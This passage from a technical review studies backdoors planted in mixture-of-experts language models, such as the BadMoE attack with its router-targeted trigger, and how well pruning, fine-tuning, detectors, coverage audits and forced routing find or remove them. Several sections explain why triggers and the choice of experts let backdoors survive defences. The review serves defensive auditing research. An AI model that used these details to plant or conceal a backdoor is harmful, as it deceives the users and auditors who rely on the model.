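- Quantization to four bits might disturb the backdoor by rounding the weights.
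- Decoding defences change how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities.
- CROW fine-tunes the model to make its internal vectors more consistent from layer to layer.
- BAIT searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger, and flags a model that scores at least 0.9.

The table shows attack success rates for the insult backdoor in Mixtral under the first six. The last three columns are for backdoors with ordinary triggers: the phrase "Bad Magic", the name "OpenAI" and the phrase "Current year".

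| Defence | BadMoE | "Bad Magic" | "OpenAI" | "Current year" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 97.5% | 96.5% | 99.0% |
| ONION | 96.0% | 36.5% | 46.5% | 67.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 98.5% | 90.0% | 76.0% | 86.5% |
| Pruning | 85.5% | 82.0% | 19.5% | 11.0% |
| Quantization | 99.0% | 97.5% | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Decoding | 98.0% | 94.5% | 95.5% | 98.0% |
| CROW | 81.5% | 34.0% | 0% | 36.0% |

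BadMoE kept at least 81.5% of its success under every defence. Wang and colleagues suggest that low usage on clean data protects the infected experts from pruning, fine-tuning and CROW.

The other columns show that storing a backdoor in underused experts isn't enough to protect it. In their matched comparisons, the researchers trained the ordinary backdoors into the same underused experts, with the same data and settings, and changed only the trigger. Yet CROW completely removed the backdoor triggered by "OpenAI", and pruning left it with a success rate of 19.5%. BadMoE's trigger reliably sends its tokens to those experts, so perhaps more of its backdoor is stored there and less in the attention layers, which clean training does change. Each backdoor was trained only once, so smaller differences in the table may be noise.

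In a further experiment with ONION, Wang and colleagues varied the trigger and the choice of experts separately. They trained either two underused experts or every expert in the layer, and paired each choice with either "Bad Magic" or a trigger designed for the router. In Mixtral, whichever experts they trained, ONION cut the attack's success by about 60 points with "Bad Magic" and by at most 3 points with the designed trigger. In OLMoE, it cut success by 56.5 to 60 points with "Bad Magic" and by 17 to 19 points with the designed trigger. Nearly all the difference came from the trigger, probably because the attack's search for triggers favours natural-looking text, which ONION is less likely to delete.

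More data makes the fine-tuning defence only slightly more effective. Wang and colleagues used LoRA to train the backdoored Mixtral on 4,000 clean Alpaca examples for three passes, and the attack still succeeded 92.5% of the time. The model already answers clean examples normally, so training on them does little to change its response to the trigger. The same is true of dense models, and earlier research found that their backdoors survived several kinds of safety training. Training all the weights instead of using LoRA might remove more of the backdoor.

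BAIT scored every backdoored model below its threshold of 0.9, so it missed them all. The three backdoored versions of Mixtral scored 0.03 to 0.08 higher than the clean versions, but the backdoored versions of OLMoE all scored lower than the clean ones. Any threshold low enough to catch the backdoored OLMoE models would therefore also flag the clean ones.

Zhao and colleagues also tested two similar defences on an attack they designed themselves, BadSwitch, which targets experts that respond strongly to poisoned data. In Switch Transformer, an older model with eight experts per layer, ONION reduced the attack's success rate by 5 to 26 percentage points across four data sets, and retraining on clean data reduced it by 7 to 16 points. In every case, at least 65% of triggered inputs still worked. Retraining also lowered clean accuracy by about 17 points on both text-generation data sets. BadSwitch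 does not look for underused experts, so these results are further evidence that a backdoor can survive such defences without hiding in underused experts.

### Comparing the model with a trusted checkpoint

An auditor with a clean copy of the original model can look for changes instead of bad behaviour. But legitimate fine-tuning also changes a model, so Wang and colleagues compared a backdoored Mixtral with a version fine-tuned on clean data. They measured how much each differed from the original on 200 prompts without the trigger.

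They report the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If $s$ is a score that should be higher for the backdoored model, then, ignoring ties,

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{backdoored}} > s_{\text{benign}})$$

where each score comes from a randomly chosen prompt run on that model. A useless score gives 0.5, and a perfect one gives 1.

| Change from the original model | AUROC | Backdoored cases flagged | Benign cases flagged |
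| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Router's probabilities | 0.427 | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| How often it selects each expert | 0.494 | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| Size of the experts' outputs | 0.883 | 55.0% | 1.0% |
| All three combined | 0.729 | 13.0% | 8.5% |

The router signals performed close to chance, as expected from an attack that leaves the router's weights unchanged. The length (norm) of the experts' output vectors was much more informative. Combining the three signals made the audit worse, because the router signals mostly added noise.

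The AUROC of 0.883 measures how well the score separates prompts run on particular models. It does not show how often the score would correctly classify a new model, which would require testing many backdoored and benign models. That test could easily give a different result, because benign fine-tunes vary in how strongly they change a model.

The audit located both infected experts, using either the size of their outputs or the size of the changes to their weights. The weight changes were easy to spot because the attack had left the weights of every other expert in the layer unchanged. But their size did not distinguish the attack from benign fine-tuning. Across six settings, the median ratio of the attack's weight changes to those from benign fine-tuning was 1.001, and the attack made the larger change in only three.

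This comparison may have been harder than a real audit, because Wang and colleagues trained the same parts of their benign models as of the attacked ones, including the same two experts. People seldom fine-tune just two experts in one layer for ordinary purposes, so an auditor who found this pattern would have good reason to investigate further.

The same signals were much worse at picking out triggered prompts. Their combined AUROC was 0.576, and an alarm flagged 9% of triggered prompts and 5% of clean ones. If 1% of prompts contained the trigger, fewer than 2% of the flagged prompts would contain it. Clustering the model's internal vectors worked reliably in the tested streams when at least 10% of inputs contained the trigger, but not when only 1% to 5% did. An attacker who uses a backdoor sparingly would therefore probably evade both methods.

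### Removing or avoiding underused experts

If the backdoor is in underused experts, a defender can try disabling those experts without finding the trigger. Wang and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. One removes every expert whose usage falls below a threshold. The other, rerouting, ranks the experts in each layer by their usage on 100 trigger-free prompts, then blocks the least used ones. This means two of the eight experts per layer in Mixtral and eight of the 64 in OLMoE. Tokens that would have gone to a blocked expert go to the remaining expert with the highest score.

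The table shows how each defence affected the attack, the quality of answers to ordinary chat prompts (rated from 1 to 10 by another language model), and performance at summarizing conversations and classifying product reviews.

| Model | Defence | Attack success | Answer quality | Summary score (ROUGE-1) | Review accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixtral | None | 100% | 5.89 | 38.22 | 74.83% |
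| Mixtral | Removal | 0% | 3.27 | 29.81 | 46.33% |
| Mixtral | Rerouting | 18.0% | 5.30 | 35.98 | 56.33% |
| OLMoE | None | 100% | 5.43 | 31.56 | 52.00% |
| OLMoE | Removal | 0% | 2.93 | 5.90 | 24.00% |
| OLMoE | Rerouting | 0.5% | 4.47 | 22.09 | 47.00% |

Removal stopped the attack but ruined the models. Wang and colleagues conclude that low-frequency experts are not necessarily redundant, which fits the pruning studies described earlier. However, their thresholds were 25% for Mixtral and 12.5% for OLMoE, the usage each expert would have if routing were even. The defence therefore removed every expert with below-average usage, which was probably more than half of all experts where usage was uneven. The test provides very little evidence about how much removing only the rarest experts would harm a model.

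Rerouting looks better partly because it disabled fewer experts. It still lowered Mixtral's accuracy on product reviews by 18.5 points and OLMoE's summary score by almost a third. An operator would have to be quite suspicious of a model to accept such losses, and might prefer to download a clean copy of the original. Blocking only a few experts per layer in a model with 128 or more might reduce performance less, but Wang and colleagues tested no model with that many.

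In Mixtral, the attack still worked on nearly a fifth of triggered prompts after rerouting. In another test, switching off both infected experts removed the attack completely, so this defence may have failed to block at least one of them because it ranked too high on the 100 prompts. All the experts in a Mixtral layer run fairly often, which makes the ranking sensitive to the choice of prompts.

Both defences depend on finding data on which the infected experts are underused. In one OLMoE model, the two infected experts were the busiest in their layer on conversations, so a defender who ranked experts by their use on conversations would have kept both. The defences also rely on the attacker having chosen underused experts. When Wang and colleagues planted the backdoor in the two most used experts, it succeeded 84.5% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and task. Disabling underused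 experts would not have removed those backdoors.

The measured losses may also be too low, since both of the unrelated tasks are in English. Rasymas and Kvedaras found that deleting a quarter of the experts, chosen using English text, did far more damage in Lithuanian than in English. A defender who blocks underused experts could do similar harm without noticing.

### Detectors that do not need the trigger

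In 2026, researchers published several detectors that need no knowledge of the trigger. None appears to have a published test on a mixture-of-experts model, so we can only infer how well they would find a backdoor in particular experts.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a clean public model and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal vectors on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model should learn the suspect's normal behaviour but not its response to a trigger that those prompts don't contain. They then run both models on new prompts and score each prompt $x$ by how much the models disagree:

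$$s(x) = \sum_{l}\Big(1-\cos\big(h_l^{\text{clean}}(x),\,h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

Here $h_l(x)$ is a model's vector after layer $l$ at the last token of the prompt, and the cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way.

Prompts related to the trigger often score highly too, which makes the method useful to an auditor who doesn't know the exact trigger. One backdoored model recited a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Out of 518 groups of test prompts, the group with ordinary questions about Harry Potter ranked first, about six standard deviations above the average. An auditor could read the top of the list and work out what to investigate. Across eight backdoored models, prompts with the actual trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones.

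Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote a few test groups to be close to the triggers, although they consider such prompts likely to appear in any large collection. They also expect the method to be much weaker when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because it has no related prompts. This is a serious problem for finding BadMoE, whose two-token trigger is chosen for its effect on the router rather than its meaning.

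The tests did not include mixture-of-experts models, and all the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The method might work well on altered experts if the original checkpoint were the clean model. Unaltered experts would start out identical in both models, so an altered one could cause disagreement whenever it ran, even without the trigger. If a different model were used as the clean one, the 10,000 prompts would give it little chance to match any expert they seldom activate, so harmless specialized experts would probably cause false alarms.

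*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorise their poisoned training examples. Given only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, such a model often writes out whole examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects 510 outputs from each model, finds strings that recur, and tests which of them change the model's attention and make its output unusually predictable. The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to activate the backdoor.

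According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. BadMoE's insult is also a fixed output, so the scanner is worth testing on BadMoE. Its success would depend on whether the model had memorised the poisoned examples, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation when they tried the scanner on their own backdoor.

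*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) identified five internal features in Qwen3-8B that several different backdoors affected strongly. A classifier trained on such features from one backdoor could recognise triggered prompts for others. Because it classifies prompts rather than models, it could help an operator monitor a model in use, but it would not help an auditor whose prompts never include the trigger. Suppressing a single feature cut the success rate by 96% for a backdoor made by fine-tuning, but by at most 42% for a similar one made by editing weights directly.

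All these methods rely on a backdoor producing unusual internal activity. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) warns that backdoors planted during pre-training may work through a model's normal mechanisms, which would make them harder for these methods to detect. The router-only backdoor in OLMoE raises a similar concern, because it uses unaltered experts.

Methods that read the weights seem better suited to rarely used experts, because a changed weight is visible whether or not any input activates it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect's and translates the main directions of change into ranked lists of words. In 11 of 12 settings, all based on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B, a word naming the hidden behaviour appeared in the top ten. The method also worked on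 backdoors trained to leave no trace on ordinary text, which comparisons of activations and outputs missed. Attackers could hide a backdoor from the weight comparison in other ways, but the activation and output comparisons still detected it, so an auditor has good reason to use both kinds.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A version of their method that searches for the trigger ranked it as highly in a control model as in a backdoored one. Finding a trigger-like string in the weights therefore doesn't prove that it activates anything, just as finding the altered experts in Mixtral didn't prove that the changes were malicious. An auditor still has to put the string into a prompt and check the model's response.

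In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered part of the trigger without running the suspect model, for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small dense models. In eight models trained with an added penalty, the trigger still ranked first somewhere in the weights, but another token had the highest score overall. This could be a greater problem in a mixture-of-experts model, because the weight matrices of any of its thousands of experts might give a harmless token a higher score than the trigger.

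## Measuring whether a test set covers every expert

An auditor who tests a model by running it, rather than by reading its weights, needs to know which experts the test set activates. The simplest measure is expert coverage. Let $n_{l,i}$ be the number of test tokens for which the router in layer $l$ selects expert $i$. In a model with $L$ layers of $N$ routed experts, coverage at a minimum count of $m$ is

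$$C_m = \frac{\text{number of experts with } n_{l,i} \ge m}{L\,N}$$

The formula leaves out shared experts, which would only raise the figure.

Coverage can depend heavily on $m$. The calibration set that Lee and colleagues used for Qwen3-30B-A3B had a coverage of 99.98% at $m = 1$ but only 84.2% at $m = 512$. Because an expert's tokens can cluster in a few documents, an auditor should also set a minimum number of prompts for each expert.

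### Stricter versions

A plain count, like usage, ignores gate weights. An auditor could instead require a minimum total gate weight for each expert, but many tiny weights can add up to that minimum. An expert that runs on 10,000 tokens at a weight of 0.01 has the same total as one that runs on 100 tokens at a weight of 1. The auditor can avoid this problem by counting only the tokens on which the expert's gate weight exceeds a threshold, such as 0.1.

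Coverage by domain counts each expert separately in each domain, such as code, medicine or Swahili. With five domains, Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30,720 combinations of expert and domain. Full coverage is probably unattainable because some specialised experts may almost never run outside their own domains.

A behaviour might also depend on several experts running together, so a test could count pairs or larger sets, but the number of possible sets grows very quickly with their size. The table shows this growth for one layer that selects 8 of 128 experts. Its last column assumes that the test repeats as few sets as possible, so a real test would need far more tokens.

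| Size of set | Possible sets | Sets that one token activates | Fewest tokens that could cover them all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 128 | 8 | 16 |
| 2 | 8,128 | 28 | 291 |
| 3 | 341,376 | 56 | 6,096 |
| 8 | 1.43 trillion | 1 | 1.43 trillion |

Covering every set of eight experts is impossible in practice. Covering pairs is realistic for experts with ordinary usage, but not for rare ones. If the router chose experts independently, two that each run on one token in 10,000 would run together on one token in 100 million.

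### Neuron coverage as a precedent

Software engineers have long measured code coverage, the share of a program's code that a set of tests runs. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed a similar measure for neural networks called neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. Ordinary code coverage was useless for neural networks because, in most of the systems they tested, one random input ran all of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

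Pei and colleagues' software altered test inputs to activate more neurons and to make several models built for the same task disagree. They pursued both goals because they expected that activating many neurons might not expose many errors on its own. The software found thousands of errors in 15 models. In one case, a self-driving model steered into a guard rail when the picture of the road was slightly darker.

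One of their own examples shows a gap in the measure. They imagine a network that wrongly labels a face as a car when its "nose" and "red" neurons are both active, as they might be for a picture of a clown. If separate tests showed an ordinary face and a red car, the first would activate the "nose" neuron and the second the "red" neuron. Neuron coverage would then count both neurons as covered, although no test had activated them at the same time.

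Neuron coverage can also reach its maximum too easily. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon, 2019) cites earlier experiments in which about 25 random inputs activated nearly all of a network's neurons. For LeNet-1, a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, two inputs were enough, because most inputs activate every neuron. However, coverage rises at different speeds in different networks, and ten random inputs activated only 30.5% of neurons on average across three networks of this type.

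Sekhon proposed a stricter measure that takes two neurons in one layer and one in the next, and checks which on/off combinations of each pair have occurred. Ten random inputs covered 8.9% of these combinations. A set of 550 inputs designed to raise coverage reached 31%, compared with 98.5% for ordinary neuron coverage. Some of the missing combinations may be impossible to reach, since a neuron that is always active never produces the combinations that require it to be off.

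Models with higher coverage also don't seem to be more robust. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, compared 25 measures on 100 image classifiers. One measure, the CLEVER score, estimates how much an attacker must alter an image to change the model's answer. Its correlation with neuron coverage was between −0.16 and −0.29, so models with higher coverage were, if anything, slightly less robust.

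This result is only indirectly relevant to auditors, who want to know whether a test set with higher coverage finds more faults in a single model. Dong and colleagues used the same test images for every model trained on a given data set, so the differences in coverage came from the models. In a second analysis, which comes somewhat closer to the auditors' question, they retrained the models on additional images made to fool them. They found almost no relationship between the rise in coverage from these images and the gain in robustness, except for a negative correlation for a related coverage measure.

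Later researchers tried to improve on neuron coverage. One prominent successor, Neural Coverage or NLC (2023), avoids thresholds by measuring how much the outputs of neurons in a layer vary, separately and together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that it fails as a coverage measure for several reasons:

- Adding tests can lower it. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, although the larger test set includes everything in the smaller one.
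- NLC's designers avoid such falls by ignoring any test that would lower the value, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. Over 20 random orders of the same images, the lowest value was up to 10.42% below the highest.
- It has no maximum, so a tester can't tell when to stop.
- It adds up the values for all layers, and in the networks tested the last layer supplied more than 89% of the total.

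Kim and colleagues also object to treating coverage as a measure of how well tests find faults, because a set of only unusual cases may find many faults while covering little of the network. In a small experiment with 101 deliberately faulty versions of a classifier, the ordinary test images exposed 44, and a set of slightly altered images, a kind that NLC's designers had assumed to be weaker, exposed 46.

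### Which criticisms apply to experts

Expert coverage avoids most of the formal problems with NLC. $C_m$ never falls when an auditor adds tests, doesn't depend on their order, and has a maximum of 100%. An average gate weight or a measure of how evenly the test set uses the experts could fall as tests are added. For example, adding prompts that all use the same few experts would make usage less even, although the test set would still cover everything it did before.

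Experts also have a more natural threshold than neurons, because an unselected expert contributes nothing to the output, while a neuron just below the chosen threshold still affects it. In this respect, an expert with a count of zero resembles a line of code that never ran.

A single coverage figure for all layers can still hide a poorly covered layer. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers with 128 experts each, so a test set could reach 98% coverage overall even if only 8 experts in one layer ever ran. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting each layer separately, which is just as sensible for experts.

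Their objection about finding faults applies in full. The OLMoE backdoor in experts that were busy on conversations, described earlier, is one example.

The analogy between expert coverage and code coverage fails for backdoors. Pei and colleagues describe a program that fails only when its input is one particular number. The instructions for that number are a separate piece of code, so a code coverage report would list them as never run. A backdoor in an expert uses the same weights as the expert's ordinary work, so a coverage report would have no separate entry for it.

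Stricter measures may not solve this. Kim and colleagues point out that even when meeting one criterion guarantees meeting another, the stricter one may not find more faults, and the experimental evidence is inconclusive. They suggest planting faults in a model and comparing test sets that each contain the previous one. The same experiment with backdoors in chosen experts would show whether raising coverage from, say, 90% to 99% helps an auditor.

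### Coverage soon stops distinguishing between data sets

Expert coverage can saturate, as neuron coverage does. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Ying, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied 13 public mixture-of-experts models. They scored each neuron by how much it supported the tokens the model produced, and kept the top 0.1% in each layer. They counted an expert as active if at least one of its neurons was in this group on at least one example, so being selected by the router was not enough.

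Even with this stricter definition, data sets drawn from mathematics, code and general questions typically activated more than 90% of experts. The share rose with the diversity of the data, but it was soon so high that it barely distinguished more diverse data sets from less diverse ones. The share of active neurons distinguished them better. By this measure, 600 examples from three domains were about as diverse as 900 from one.

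This result depends on counting an expert as covered if even one example activates it. Ying and colleagues also counted the experts that were active in at least 60% of examples. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, these made up only 2.8% to 14.1% of experts in five models, and some were shared experts. An auditor could set the minimum somewhere between one example and 60% of examples, so that coverage still rises as the test set improves.

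A coverage percentage near its maximum can also leave out useful information. If a test set covers 90% of the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 614 experts remain uncovered, and an auditor could use a list of them to decide where to look next. Neuron counts could add detail about the experts that did run. Zhou and colleagues found that the important neurons within an expert vary between domains, so an expert with a high token count may still have many neurons that the test has barely used.

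### More coverage does not always mean better data

In *Beyond Global Routing Aggregation*, a study of model compression, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) directly compare coverage with results. They shrink models that handle both images and text by merging groups of similar experts, using a calibration set to decide which ones to merge. In one experiment, they reduced DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny to 62.5% of its experts using four calibration sets, each with 384 examples from three sources. They defined coverage as the share of experts that were among the 16 most used for at least one source while the model wrote its answers.

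| Calibration sources | Coverage | Average score on two tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TextVQA, ChartQA, ScienceQA | 41.1% | 39.69 |
| DocVQA, AI2D, RealWorldQA | 40.2% | 42.05 |
| DocVQA, ChartQA, ScienceQA | 39.4% | 40.30 |
| TextVQA, DocVQA, ChartQA | 37.8% | 40.56 |

The set with the highest coverage produced the lowest score. This is a reason not to choose data by coverage alone, but it is weak evidence that coverage does harm. The coverage figures differ by only 3.3 percentage points. The two tests had 500 and 900 questions, so sampling error could explain much of the 2.36-point gap between the best and worst scores. The experiment also measured coverage of heavily used experts, so it provides little evidence about rare ones.

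They also found that, in the four models they examined, writing answers relied on fewer experts than processing images. Image tokens greatly outnumber answer tokens, so an auditor's combined count would mostly describe the images. An expert might then appear well covered even if it had never run while the model was writing. Long prompts with short answers could cause the same problem in a text model.

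### What a coverage report could contain

It is unclear whether any developer or evaluator publishes a report on expert coverage. Some of the necessary figures appear in research on quantization, such as the counts by Lee and colleagues. Collecting them should take little extra computation when the auditor can run the model's weights, because the router already selects experts and the software only has to record its selections. Users of an online service would normally depend on the provider for the counts.

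A useful report would name the exact model and test set and include four things:

1. For every expert in every layer, the number of tokens and prompts that activated it and its average gate weight, with separate figures for each domain and for prompts and answers.
2. A list of the least covered experts, including any that never ran. For those, it would also give the upper limit on usage that the sample size allows.
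3. The inputs that reached the least covered experts, with the relevant tokens marked.
4. The model's behaviour on those inputs, compared with the expected answers or with a trusted checkpoint.

Suppose an evaluator tests a layer that selects two of its four experts for each token. The test set has 500 prose prompts and 500 code prompts, each 100 tokens long. For brevity, this example ignores the model's answers.

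| Expert | Tokens from prose | Tokens from code | Total tokens | Prompts | Average gate weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 48,000 | 42,000 | 90,000 | 1,000 | 0.60 |
| B | 45,000 | 25,000 | 70,000 | 1,000 | 0.45 |
| C | 7,000 | 32,960 | 39,960 | 900 | 0.36 |
| D | 0 | 40 | 40 | 2 | 0.10 |

Every expert ran, so coverage is 100% if an expert counts as covered after one token, and 75% if the minimum is 100 tokens. If D always ran alongside A, it never ran with B or C, so the test covered four of the six possible pairs, or 67%.

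The row for D is more useful to the evaluator than any of these percentages. Suppose both prompts that reached D asked for help with COBOL, an old programming language. If the evaluator writes 200 more prompts about COBOL and D again runs on 20 tokens in each, its count rises to 4,040 tokens in 202 prompts, and coverage at a minimum of 100 tokens reaches 100%.

The evaluator then checks the answers. Correct answers would be only modest evidence about D, because its average gate weight is 0.10 and A supplied most of the routed output on those tokens. Running the same prompts with D removed would show whether D affected the answers. D has still received no tokens from prose, so the evaluator might try prose about COBOL next.

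A backdoor in D with a trigger unrelated to COBOL could leave all of these figures unchanged.

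## Forcing experts to run

An auditor who has a model's weights can make any expert run on any token, whatever the router would have chosen. There are four main ways to intervene, each suited to a different question.

| Intervention | What it can reveal | What it leaves unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every expert on every token, but discard the outputs of experts the router did not select | How each expert transforms ordinary tokens | Whether those outputs would change the model's answer |
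| Force a chosen expert into the top $k$ on ordinary inputs | Whether the expert's response to those inputs can change the answer | How the expert responds to other inputs |
| Find inputs that the unchanged router sends to the expert | What the expert does in normal use | What it does on inputs missing from the search |
| Replace the expert with a trusted copy, or set its output to zero | Whether a behaviour depends on that expert | Behaviours that the auditor's prompts never produce |

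Engineers calibrate quantized models with the method that discards outputs, and vLLM's *Add MoE Support* includes sample code for it. This method only provides measurements and leaves the model's answers unchanged, so it can't bring out a hidden behaviour, however many experts run.

Forced routing changes a layer's output. In the four-expert layer described earlier, the router chose A and B for the first token, and the layer's output was 5.75. Suppose an auditor replaces B with D, keeping B's gate weight of 0.375, and D's output is 8. The layer's output becomes 3 + 1 + 2.50 + 3.00 = 9.50, and every later layer receives the altered value.

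### Activating an expert is not enough

Wang and colleagues used forced routing on models with BadMoE backdoors, making the infected experts run on 200 clean prompts per model at the positions where the trigger would have been. They kept the number of active experts and their total gate weight the same. On 200 triggered prompts, they either restored the infected experts' original weights (replacement) or set those experts' outputs to zero (zeroing), and then did the same to an equal number of other experts. The table shows how many of the 200 prompts produced the attacker's output.

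| Prompts | Intervention | Mixtral | OLMoE | DeepSeek-MoE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triggered | None | 196 | 198 | 199 |
| Triggered | Restore infected experts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Triggered | Zero infected experts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Triggered | Restore other experts | 196 | 198 | 199 |
| Triggered | Zero other experts | 197 | 198 | 199 |
| Clean | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean | Force infected experts to run | 0 | 0 | 0 |

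The attack needed the infected experts, but running them was not enough to produce it. Each observed rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.9%.

Restoring the other experts is a weak control because the attack never changed their weights, so restoring them leaves the model unchanged and the counts identical. Zeroing them is more informative because it shows that disturbing the layer does not by itself stop the attack. This control would still be weak if the router seldom selected those experts on the triggered prompts.

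Forced routing failed because it raises an infected expert's gate weight from zero but doesn't alter the vector that the expert receives, and the attacker's training encourages a large change in the expert's output only on the trigger. The expert's direct effect on its layer is its gate weight times that change. If the gate weight is 0.5 and the size of the change is 0.1 on clean text and 20 on the trigger, the direct effect is 0.05 on clean text and 10 on the trigger.

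Measurements of the infected experts fit this explanation. When Wang and colleagues added the trigger to 500 prompts, the typical size of one infected expert's outputs rose from 0.122 to 0.599 in OLMoE, from 0.295 to 4.566 in DeepSeek-MoE and from 0.660 to 1.312 in Mixtral. These averages cover all the tokens that the expert processed, including ordinary ones, so the rise on the trigger itself was probably larger. The other infected expert in each model changed much less, which suggests that one of the pair produced most of the backdoor's effect.

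In all 200 prompts tested on each model, the trigger reached at least one of the chosen experts both before and after the attacker trained them. Restoring the original weights removed the attack without changing which experts the trigger reached in that layer. An auditor who found an input that activates a suspicious expert would therefore still have to check what the model did with that input.

The forced-routing test does not show that the expert alone distinguishes the trigger from clean text. The attacker also retrained the attention layers, which may need the trigger's tokens to carry the expert's signal to the answer. A more direct test would run the model on a clean prompt and insert the trigger's internal vector just before the infected layer. If the attacker's output appeared, the vector and the expert would be enough to produce it without the trigger's text.

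Forcing every expert to run on ordinary prompts is a poor test for this kind of backdoor, because it found nothing in three backdoored models. It could still expose a cruder attack, in which an infected expert produces the attacker's output on nearly any input.

### Oddities that the test creates

Forced routing can also make a harmless expert look suspicious. An expert that normally handles Iranian place names has had little training on Python code. If an auditor sends it Python tokens, it may produce unusually large or meaningless outputs, and the model may then write strange text that it would never write in normal use.

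*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) studies the general problem. Researchers often edit a network's internal vectors to learn what they do, and these edits can create vectors that no real input produces. For example, suppose all natural vectors lie within a distance of 1 from the origin, including (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin and therefore outside the natural range.

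They found such unnatural vectors with three common editing methods. Some were harmless because the later layers ignored the difference. In constructed examples, others activated pathways that natural inputs never used, and the network then behaved as the researcher's hypothesis predicted, but for the wrong reason. The three methods did not include forced routing, but the same thing could happen with it. An auditor who expects a certain expert to be malicious might force it to run, see a bad answer and wrongly conclude that the expert causes bad answers in normal use.

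Changing the number of active experts adds to this risk. *Elastic MoE* (2025) reports that as the number rose above that used in training, performance held steady at first but soon fell, which the paper attributes to combinations of experts that had never trained together. *Training Matryoshka Mixture-of-Experts for Elastic Inference-Time Expert Utilization* (2025) found severe losses when ordinary models ran with a different number of experts, particularly a smaller one. These experiments changed the number throughout the model, so forcing one extra expert in one layer should do much less damage. Swapping the expert in for another is still safer than adding it, because the number stays the same.

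Even a swap can affect the answer. As *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added more noise to the routing, the next token that the model had originally ranked first fell further down its ranking. The choice of experts also matters more for some tokens and layers than for others. In the experiment by Yoon and colleagues described earlier, the advantage of the best alternative set on hard tokens was 11.4 percentage points in Qwen3-30B-A3B's first layer, 12.8 in a middle layer and about 20 in the last. On easy tokens, it was at most 0.4 points in any of these layers. An auditor should therefore expect forced routing to have its largest harmless effects on uncertain tokens and in late layers.

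The best control is to force the same expert to run on the same tokens in a trusted checkpoint. If the expert's output is eight times its usual size in both models, the unfamiliar tokens are the likely cause. If this happens only in the suspect model, the expert or an earlier part of the model has changed.

### Switching an expert off

Zeroing an expert seems simple, but the auditor also has to decide what happens to the other experts' gate weights. In the four-expert layer, suppose the auditor disables B, leaving A with a gate weight of 0.625. There are at least four options:

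- Freezing keeps A's weight at 0.625 and leaves B's place empty.
- Renormalization raises A's weight to 1, so that the remaining weights still add up to one.
- Removal brings in C as a replacement and recalculates the weights as 0.77 for A and 0.23 for C.
- Unnormalized re-routing also brings in C, but uses the original router scores of 0.50 and 0.15 as weights.

*Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares these options with the least active half of the experts in every layer disabled. Within each model, the disabled experts are the same for all four options. The table shows perplexity on WikiText-2, where lower is better.

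| Model | Intact | Removal | Freezing | Renormalization | Unnormalized re-routing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMoE | 10.89 | 232.77 | 798.58 | 16,072.70 | 352.42 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 9.00 | 45.20 | 17.21 | 258,621.64 | 16.64 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8.01 | 10.90 | 11.23 | 11.54 | 111.84 |

For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, freezing and renormalization ran the same experts, but the perplexities differed by a factor of about 15,000. This model and OLMoE were trained with gate weights that sum to less than one. Renormalization raises the sum to one, which makes the experts' outputs too large relative to the vector that bypasses them. Qwen3's gate weights always summed to one in training, so it degrades most when the auditor stops rescaling them.

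The wrong choice could therefore produce a false result in a backdoor test. If switching off an expert leaves the model unable to write sentences, the attacker's output will disappear whether or not that expert contained the backdoor. The risk is greatest when an auditor disables many experts at once, and much smaller with one or two in a single layer. Auditors can guard against a false result by disabling the same number of other experts in the same way and checking that the model still answers clean prompts normally. Replacing an expert with a trusted copy avoids the problem because the gate weights stay the same.

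Replacing experts with trusted copies would do nothing against the router-only backdoor in *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, because the copies are identical to the experts they replace. An auditor who replaces experts should also test the model with its original routers restored.

### A combined audit

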